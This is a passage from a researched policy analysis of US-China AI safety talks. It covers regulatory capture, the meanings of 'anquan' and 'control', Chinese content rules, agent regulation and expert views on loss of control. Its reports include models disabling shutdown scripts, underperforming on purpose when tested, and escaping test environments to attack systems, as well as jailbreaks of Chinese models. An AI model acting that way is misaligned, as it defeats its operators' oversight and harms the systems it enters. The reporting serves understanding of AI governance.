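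Roytburg also noticed that Bessent's notification mechanism closely resembled Amodei's request to the Council. But Bessent proposed it three days before Amodei spoke, and American officials had been discussing a channel with Beijing since May. The September essay could have encouraged the proposal, though it cannot have started the discussion. Trump still opposed regulation, so Amodei had not persuaded him that a slowdown was needed.

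### Would the rules favour large companies?

Critics suspect that the companies want rules because rules would protect them from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that complex requirements would keep start-ups out of the market because a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, cannot afford the staff to comply.

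The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a rule required tests, evaluators and reports that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large company might welcome the rule even if it reduced no risk.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, raised a related objection at the Security Council. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Pakistan's foreign minister similarly warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to poorer countries.

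Amodei answers that Anthropic has advocated regulation even though this attracts accusations of hype and regulatory capture. That argument is weak, because a company that wanted capture would also put up with the accusations. A better reply is that the proposed rules apply to frontier models, which a ten-person start-up could not afford to train. The rules would affect medium-sized developers more than start-ups, especially those that release open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model after users have downloaded it. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by exempting models below a certain level of capability and paying for some of the tests themselves.

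Anthropic's first step also carries a risk for the company. It agreed to give independent evaluators an employee's level of access before any rival had to, and they could discover embarrassing failures. Its support for chip restrictions is less convincing evidence of good faith, because the restrictions burden Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

Regulatory capture does not explain the talks well, whatever the companies' reasons for wanting rules. The company that asked most insistently for rules was one the Trump administration had blacklisted and was fighting in court. The technology investors with more influence over Trump wanted fewer rules, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly disagreed with Amodei and Altman the week they addressed the Security Council.

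### Does restraint at home need an agreement abroad?

Suppose Washington made American companies wait three months between finishing a frontier model and releasing it. A Chinese company that was three months behind could release its own model on the same day without developing it any faster. If Beijing imposed the same wait, the American lead would stay at three months. Each government might therefore accept a delay for its own companies only if the other did the same and could prove it. Proof would be difficult, because a company could appear to comply while using an unreleased model internally to build the next one.

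Trump follows this logic when he warns that regulation would help China, although he uses it to reject rules rather than to seek a joint agreement. The Chinese record supports it too. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Beijing loosened its rules when it feared falling behind, so an agreement that slowed both countries might let it restrain its companies with less fear of doing so.

But that logic applies only to rules that slow a company down or limit its capabilities. A duty to report incidents within a day would barely slow a developer, and either government could impose one without the other's help. Both governments have also accepted larger losses alone. The United States took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of customers for more than two weeks, and Hegseth was willing to give up a model whose capabilities he had called "exquisite". China wiped out much of an industry in 2021 without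 asking any other country to do the same. Neither government cited the lack of an international agreement as an obstacle when it publicly explained these decisions.

The terms of the dialogue do not suggest that either government is using it to restrain its own companies. The September texts place no duties on developers, and they contain almost nothing that an American official could cite against an American company as a promise to Beijing. The trade officials who negotiated the texts do not regulate AI companies.

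Each government has a clearer reason to want restraints on the other's companies than on its own, because it has no authority over the other's. Only Beijing could order Moonshot to withhold a more dangerous successor to Kimi K2.7, and it would have to do so before the company published the weights.

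## What do China's leaders mean by keeping AI under control?

Beijing can make Moonshot hold back a dangerous model, but whether it would depends on what Chinese leaders are trying to control. Xi said at the White House that AI should stay "always under human control", and Chinese officials use much the same language about several different risks. An AI agent might disable the program its operators use to shut it down, a chatbot might tell its users that the Communist Party should give up power, or driverless taxis might put thousands of drivers out of work, who might then protest. Many Western listeners probably took Xi to mean the first kind of risk, a machine that disobeys its operators.

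A government could worry that chatbots will spread dissent or that driverless taxis will put drivers out of work without fearing that AI agents will escape human control. China can address the first two worries without another country's agreement. It already blocks Western chatbots, and it can restrict taxi companies. But an agent that escaped from an American laboratory could reach Chinese computers before the Chinese government knew it existed. Fear of losing technical control would therefore give China's leaders a better reason to talk to Washington than fear of dissent or unemployment.

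### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) means "safety" or "security", depending on the context. Officials use it for AI systems that work reliably, for networks that can withstand hackers, and for "content security", which includes keeping politically sensitive material from the public. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous.

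The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and official translators usually have to pick one. Xi used the word repeatedly in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The bilingual text of his *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) translates it as "security" in a question about algorithms that take part in decisions, and as "safety and security" where he balances it against development. The stock phrase 安全、可靠、可控 literally means "safe, reliable and controllable", but the official English is "safe, secure and controllable". Someone reading only the English would wrongly think Xi had distinguished safety from security there.

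"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as loose. When Xi applied it to AI in 2017, he meant that China should produce the technology itself under the government's authority, according to The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that control can also mean political control or cybersecurity. She finds Xi's use of *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control", more interesting because it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving.

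The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how much *anquan* can cover. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework's list of risks inherent in the technology includes models that hide their abilities from testers, training data that leads a model to produce illegal information, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. American officials would recognize a deceptive model as a safety problem, but export controls on chips are US policy.

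### Control of information

Chinese regulators began restricting what AI may tell people before they paid much attention to systems escaping human control. A 2022 regulation required companies whose algorithms recommend news and videos to promote "positive energy". Scholars and companies persuaded the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to soften its 2023 rules on generative AI, but the CAC kept the main political requirements.

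Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that providers and users must "adhere to core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观). They must prevent content that incites people to subvert state power (颠覆国家政权), damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. In practice, a company has to keep politically sensitive material out of its training data and filter its model's output.

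The CAC checks whether companies comply. Companies have had to register their algorithms and test them against long lists of banned words and phrases. Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams also audited models, mainly to see how often the models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan take this increase as a sign that Beijing had become more confident it could control what the models produce. They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person while a post can reach millions.

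Officials were still tightening the rules in November 2025, when they formalized requirements they had been working on with AI companies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025). Companies must filter politically sensitive content out of their training data, and a chatbot must pass an ideological test before the public can use it. In three months, the authorities had also removed nearly one million pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Some officials were reluctant to regulate much further because they feared China would fall behind.

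### What a chatbot has to pass before release

Suppose a Chinese company wants to release a model that can hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer. Under the November requirements, the company must first filter the training data for political content. Testers then ask the model political questions, such as whether the Party should allow rival parties to compete for power. The model might pass by declining to answer or giving the official position.

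The detailed requirements cover more than politics. TC260's 2024 version listed 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services such as medicine. The tests cover what a model writes, not what it could do with access to a computer.

| What the company might test | What it concerns | Do the content requirements cover it? |
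|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data contains banned political material | Political content | Yes |
| Whether the model argues against Party rule | Political content | Yes |
| Whether its answers discriminate by sex or ethnicity | Social harm | Yes |
| Whether it explains how to make a weapon | Dangerous knowledge | Only if testers count the answer as banned content |
| Whether it can break into a network by itself | Dangerous capability | No |
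| Whether it resists being shut down | Autonomy | No |

A model can therefore meet strict political standards and still be dangerous. In *China's Global AI Firewall*, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, reports that its researchers easily got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making poisons and explosives. They used English prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. Heavy content regulation had not made these two models reliably refuse dangerous requests. People have bypassed the safeguards of American models too, so the result does not show that Chinese models are worse.

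Officials know that the tests have gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told CCTV News that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In July the authorities were also building a new safety benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), it targets concerns such as data leaks and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, but testing for these would not show whether a model would escape its operators.

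### Jobs and public order

Chinese people are consistently more optimistic about AI than people in other countries, but many workers fear for their jobs. The Economist cites a state think tank's finding that 59 percent of workers worried about AI replacing them in 2025, up from 49 percent in 2024. The magazine does not name the think tank or describe the sample, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects a real change in opinion. Young people have particular reason to worry, because youth unemployment was 16 percent, roughly double the American rate.

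Taxi drivers in Wuhan blamed driverless taxis for taking their work and petitioned the government to slow the rollout. Then in late March 2026, more than a hundred of the driverless taxis suddenly stopped, stranding some passengers on highways for up to two hours. Senior officials, including some from the Ministry of Public Security, met soon afterwards to discuss such incidents. Police officials could see both the drivers' petition over jobs and the technical breakdown as threats to public order. Safety researchers fear a different kind of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its operators did not give it, and nothing suggests that the cars were doing this.

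Official documents on AI safety often cover AI's effects on jobs. When the Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, an official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. The second version of TC260's framework, published in 2025, has more on AI's effects on employment and ethics than the first, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

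Some of this concern has led to binding rules for companies. In December 2025, Beijing's city government published a ruling that firms could not dismiss employees because AI had replaced them. A commentary in state media accused firms that did so of "offloading" the risks of new technology onto workers. The ruling protects people who already have jobs, but it would not obviously help graduates whom companies don't hire because AI agents can do the work. Another rule bars AI systems from encouraging self-harm or emotional dependency, after an apparent increase in people with "AI boyfriends".

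Broader protection for workers is still only a plan. In April the government was reportedly preparing a white paper on AI and employment. By November officials planned to monitor job losses and protect affected workers, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of news reports and official statements. Officials had given no timetable for the wider AI rules.

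The Party also has reasons not to slow AI down. Xi wants the technology to help revive the economy, and a government adviser told The Economist that the Party would put its technological goals first if it had to choose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found it hard to tell whether the elite was worried about AI itself or about growing public anxiety. In Shanghai, Xi spoke about economic growth and better livelihoods and did not mention unemployment. Worry about jobs helps explain some of China's domestic rules, but there is little sign that Beijing entered talks with Washington because of it.

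### Leaders' warnings about losing control

Chinese diplomats were warning about losing control of AI years before the dialogue. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. The institute wants countries to cooperate against the risk of human extinction from AI, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging quotations.

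In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control. A science ministry advisory committee had used nearly the same words two years earlier, which suggests that the leadership adopted the phrase from experts. The phrase did not commit anyone to a particular safeguard.

The Party went further at its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting of senior leaders that sets economic and social policy for several years. The official English translation of its decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan prefers the translation "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for binding rules. The clause appears in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and biological hazards. Online content is covered in a separate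 section, so Sheehan is confident that "AI safety" here does not mean censorship. The official explainer did not mention the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss, but a later article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

Later frameworks were more explicit. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 said in the first version of its framework, in September 2024, that it could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats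 to human survival.

Version 2.0 of the framework still included political control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the framework also called for more agreement on dealing with loss of control together. Chinese officials could cite the framework in favour of international talks, although it does not mention the United States as a partner.

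Accounts of what Xi said in early 2026 differ. The Economist describes a speech in which he raised data theft and, perhaps for the first time, a technical loss of control over frontier AI. Arcesati writes that he raised the alarm while discussing future technologies in general at a January study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. She treats his July speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. If both accounts refer to the same event, The Economist's description may be too specific. Outsiders usually see only summaries of what Xi says at study sessions, so the July speech is much better evidence.

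In Shanghai, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese text (防范失控的措施越要及时完善), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries should improve those measures. Earlier in the speech, he had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Beijing commonly uses to criticize American technology restrictions.

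Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi emphasized safety in his speech more than Chinese leaders usually had. She suggests that Beijing is more worried about safety now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, but also that it wants foreign customers and governments to see China as a responsible leader in AI. Either motive could explain the speech, so the speech alone can't show which matters more. Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, though she points to Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) as a possible sign that he is worried about flaws in the models themselves.

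TC260's definitions of inherent and secondary risks make that sign harder to interpret, because together they cover almost everything about AI that might worry the Party. In version 3.0, inherent risks range from deceptive models to interrupted chip supplies. Secondary risks include AI escaping human control, but also AI's effects on social structure, culture and ethics.

Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, is nonetheless the clearest official Chinese account so far of how AI might escape its operators' control. It repeats Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring and human control word for word. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control. A box citing industry reports describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of an isolated environment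 and entered real systems to raise their scores. The last example closely matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, although the box names no company. Two months earlier, Xi had spoken of loss of control only in general terms.

### From speeches to duties

Version 3.0 is guidance rather than law. Wen said on state television that regulators could use it as a "yardstick" when judging companies. That may give it more force than a voluntary code would have in the United States, because a Chinese company that ignores official guidance risks trouble the next time it needs a regulator's approval. But there is still no compulsory test for autonomous behaviour.

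Regulators have come closest to imposing binding duties in their rules for AI agents. In March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent to install an agent called OpenClaw. Some users then lost sensitive data, and regulators banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors. Within weeks the government had asked experts to propose rules for agents. On 8 May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat agents as a separate subject of regulation, after years of rules centred on registration, content and data.

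According to The Straits Times, the May policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and says users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. For example, if an agent used to organise a company's files began deleting them, the developer should be able to detect the problem, stop the agent and restore the data. But a legal duty to "improve" is weak, because a developer can improve its monitoring and still not know whether its next model will evade it.

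The courts have added another kind of pressure. The Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to harm from AI software in an opinion analysed in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). If an agent deleted someone's files, that person would have to show both that the agent caused the damage and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the duty of care on developers and providers rises relative to that on users as AI systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and would be of little use against the catastrophes that TC260 describes.

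Other evidence suggests technical loss of control is not yet a priority for binding rules. Standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them to. In August a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, so the law was still some way off. Lu describes the requirements on the underlying models as "modest". The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

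Chinese companies have sometimes gone further than the law requires. In December 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax found that its M4 model could combine software flaws to escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. The companies made these decisions themselves. Officials may have encouraged them in private, but companies that fear hackers or bad publicity could have made the same decisions anyway.

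China has moved faster on binding rules about who may obtain its technology. Since 16 October, companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance, and a draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Such rules might stop a dangerous model from spreading, but they also keep rivals from copying valuable technology. When reports of possible restrictions appeared in the summer, Arcesati could not tell whether Beijing cared more about safety or about protecting its technology from rivals.

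The content test could become the basis for a wider safety test. Regulators who can already keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers could also require tests for hacking ability or resistance to shutdown. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release. China would then have a compulsory safety test, which the United States lacks.

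For now, the two countries have less to compare than Bessent's talk of shared testing practices suggests. China's compulsory tests mostly measure political obedience and other qualities of a model's answers, so American officials would learn little from them about whether a model could attack a bank. They would be more interested in the tests that Chinese companies such as MiniMax run on their own models, but Beijing would have to decide whether to let a foreign government see the results.

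## How widely do Chinese officials and experts share the fear of losing control of AI?

A small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. They are well connected, and some of their phrases have reached official documents. However, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as a minority in a debate that remains focused on development and competitiveness. Other advisers worry more about jobs, false information, wasted investment or American power.

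### Who advises the leadership

According to *Why China's government worries about AI*, the Party relies on trusted academics for advice about regulating AI companies because it recognizes that the companies' interests may differ from its own. Many of the academics who fear losing control of AI work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist there, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. In July 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that AI amounted to a new species far more powerful than humans, and that it would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.

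Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, chaired the science ministry committee that called in 2021 for human control of AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua centre where Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

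Some of these experts disagree with their Western counterparts about remedies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI scientist who has written about extreme risks with Yao and Xue, warns that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu answers that although open models may be easier to misuse, outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her position also suits China's AI companies, many of which release open-weight models.

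The heads of two state-backed laboratories have also spoken about the danger. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He later said the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, though his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much more, including some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhou also leads a new group drafting technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, so his views may eventually affect what companies must do.

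Security officials tend to see the danger as coming from the United States. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. His warning would apply even if American operators had full control of those models. Some security scholars also worry about losing control of AI. In late 2025 an expert at a leading national security think tank warned both that humans could lose control of AI and that technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

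Economic planners have different worries. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that around 2023 China's leaders asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy rather than leave it mostly to a regulator focused on controlling content. He Lifeng ran the commission until that year and later negotiated with Bessent in New York. According to a rumour that Sheehan repeats with heavy caveats, He Lifeng became so worried about AI's effect on employment that he commissioned a study of it. If the rumour is true, the senior Chinese official in the September talks first became concerned about AI risk because of its effect on jobs.

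The founders of the AI companies MiniMax and Moonshot have briefed China's premier, but on economic issues. Chinese company heads have generally said much less in public about the dangers of AI than American ones, although *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites warnings from Eric Xu of Huawei and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

### An association for talking to foreigners

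In February 2025 some of these experts gained a formal platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The idea came from a November 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that could join the same discussions. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some set up websites that presented them as China's institute.

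CnAISDA is a network that includes most of the leading candidates, so the government did not have to choose between them. Its members include Tsinghua, the two laboratories and a research academy under the industry ministry. Another member, an industrial development centre, had little previous connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry and balance the safety specialists.

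CnAISDA introduced itself internationally at the Paris summit where Vance said he had not come to talk about safety. A document from its launch event called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". It also called for the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is close to what Bessent asked for fifteen months later.

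CnAISDA had few means of pursuing these aims. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu said it had government support, but it was unclear from which part of the government.

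Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in international discussions, while the experts who built it seem genuinely worried. This could still give the experts more influence, because officials who want China represented abroad need people whom foreign scientists respect. Two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". The researchers see this as a possible sign of CnAISDA's influence. But DeepSeek's release of its R1 model that January had already drawn the leadership's attention to AI, so the Politburo might have discussed the risks anyway.

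### What experts wrote around the May summit

The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarized four Chinese commentaries published in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. Three of them mentioned losing control of AI.

| Author | What the author wrote about loss of control | Other main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Did not name it, but warned that others could mistake a malfunction for an attack | Misuse by non-state actors, especially in hacking and biology; the idea of an AI race |
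| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University | Named loss of control over AI agents as one of several cross-border risks | AI in nuclear command; terrorist misuse; deepfakes; employment |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Listed it among the high-risk issues to discuss | Cyberattacks; fraud; rules that Washington defines alone |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Warned that it could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social crises | The need for China and the United States to lead |

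CICIR gave loss of control the most prominence. It also argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to bring other countries into an effective governance system. That may be true, but the argument would also give Beijing equal standing with Washington.

Cai was the most guarded. She wanted the two countries to exchange information on incidents and on how they test models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had designed. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her conditions are not evidence that the fear is insincere, because an expert can fear losing control of AI and still object to those restrictions.

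The newsletter belongs to Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that convenes discussions of AI safety, so it may have chosen writers who share its interests. Concordia also tests models, and that same month its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American researchers, visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April to discuss loss of control. They spoke at two conferences and met officials privately. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they conclude that there was a basis for structured dialogue. But they went to argue for such a dialogue, and they do not describe what any Chinese official told them.

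By September Chinese commentators were also discussing crises and American behaviour. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, through malfunction or misuse, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that winning the race would not protect anyone from AI's risks. Chen's article, published in the state newspaper Global Times, mostly criticized Washington's preoccupation with China.

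### Reasons to think the fear is limited

Jake Sullivan said that Chinese officials had regarded American talk of misaligned and uncontrollable AI as "a bit abstract". Four people who attended the Geneva talks in May 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the concern as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Sullivan thought the Chinese were more interested in applying AI across their economy than in building a system as capable as a person.

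Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was also in Geneva, doubted that the Chinese were so uninterested in such systems or unaware of the risks. He pointed out that Chinese engineers follow American research closely, and that their companies were behind because they lacked computing power. Matt Sheehan's simpler explanation, in Shao's interview *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), is that a country that is behind expects others to meet the dangers first and concentrates on catching up. If he is right, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. By May 2026, Sullivan believed that Beijing's sense of urgency had already increased.

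Even then officials had not settled on a view. When Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's 2025 framework about loss of control and misuse, they said both were on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought. After Mythos appeared, some of his contacts said Chinese officials saw it as just another hacking tool, while others said officials seemed shaken. Sheehan told ChinaTalk he thought the Americans were the ones pushing AI safety onto the summit agenda.

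Sheehan also suspected that Chinese officials worried less than Americans about foreign terrorists getting hold of AI, which was Bessent's original reason for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, formerly the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council, disagreed. He thought the Party felt profoundly under siege, and that any lack of concern reflected its assumptions about what AI could do.

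Many prominent Chinese experts see AI mainly as an economic question. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects warnings that local governments are wasting money on duplicate projects and that AI may do little for productivity. Cai Fang, whom Lawfare calls arguably China's most renowned labour economist, warned that the benefits of technological progress do not trickle down to employment. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator, thought large models were overhyped and still some way from being useful tools for production. Someone who believes that has little reason to fear that the models will escape human control. But these remarks date from 2025 or earlier, before Mythos and the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and some of the speakers may have changed their minds.

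Sheehan has twice asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks by how much they worried about each over the next decade. In early 2024 they ranked the risk to jobs sixth out of seven. In early 2026 it came second, almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", and the second round took place before Mythos. But the specialists' priorities matter because they inform regulations and company policies.

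### The student survey

The most detailed figures come from an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University (Corvino and Li 2024, in *Survey*). These are China's two leading universities, and many of their graduates will have influential careers.

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
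| Developers worldwide should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 61% |

The students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans ranked it similarly in a comparable poll, so this result does not show that the Chinese students were unusually relaxed. Asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Many of them apparently thought a catastrophe was unlikely but still worth worrying about.

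The survey shows that students could support both regulation and cooperation with the United States without expecting AI to threaten humanity. It is weak evidence of what officials, or Chinese people in general, believe. The students answered anonymously but gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and some may have chosen politically safe answers to the questions about government policy. The survey is also more than two years old. In April 2024, few of the students would have used an AI agent, and none had read about one breaking into another company's systems.

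### Can published views be trusted?

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that China looks calmer about AI than it is. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang attributes the lack of visible opposition partly to censorship. The state has also crushed the independent groups, such as labour and digital rights organizations, that might turn private worries into public pressure.

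She gives the example of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticized facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When Lao later warned that a national internet identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Company heads have also learned to be careful. While the government was investigating Meta's purchase of Manus, officials barred Manus executives from leaving China. People can still complain about scams or lost jobs, especially if they present their complaints as calls for responsible governance.

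Wang's argument is convincing about surveillance, which the students surveyed in 2024 ranked first among AI risks even though Chinese academics can hardly campaign against it. But the argument does not explain why so few people seem to fear that machines will escape human control, because the authorities allow people to discuss that danger. Yao told a major conference in Shanghai that humanity would be eliminated, and he kept his post. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Western essays on highly advanced AI were freely accessible in China and were covered by major technology and finance outlets. Censors would probably act against a movement to stop China from building advanced AI, so they may be hiding opposition to building it more than fear of the technology.

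Official approval can also make a concern look more common than it is. An expert may warn about losing control of AI because leaders do, or to join what *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls a global class of technical visionaries. The essay argues that the warnings are probably not mainly a show for foreigners, because most of those it quotes were in Chinese, often in speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This is a good reason to take Huang and Zhou seriously, but it applies less to CnAISDA, which addresses foreigners in English.

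Sheehan is unsure whether Chinese elites fear AI itself or the public's anxiety about it, and his doubt mostly concerns jobs. In 2024 a Wuhan taxi company's open letter against driverless taxis caused an argument online, and several policy specialists independently told him that the episode had changed official thinking. In March 2026 a state newspaper declared that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable. Officials clearly want to manage how the public feels about AI, whatever they themselves think of the technology.

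Public anxiety is a poor explanation for official warnings about loss of control, however. Young people worry mainly about work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 People's Daily report in which about 72 percent of young respondents were concerned about good jobs and AI's effect on them. Publishing descriptions of models that disable their own shutdown scripts, as TC260 did in September, would do little to calm them. The warnings more likely reflect the influence of experts or the incidents themselves.

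### Does the Party's habit of control explain these views?

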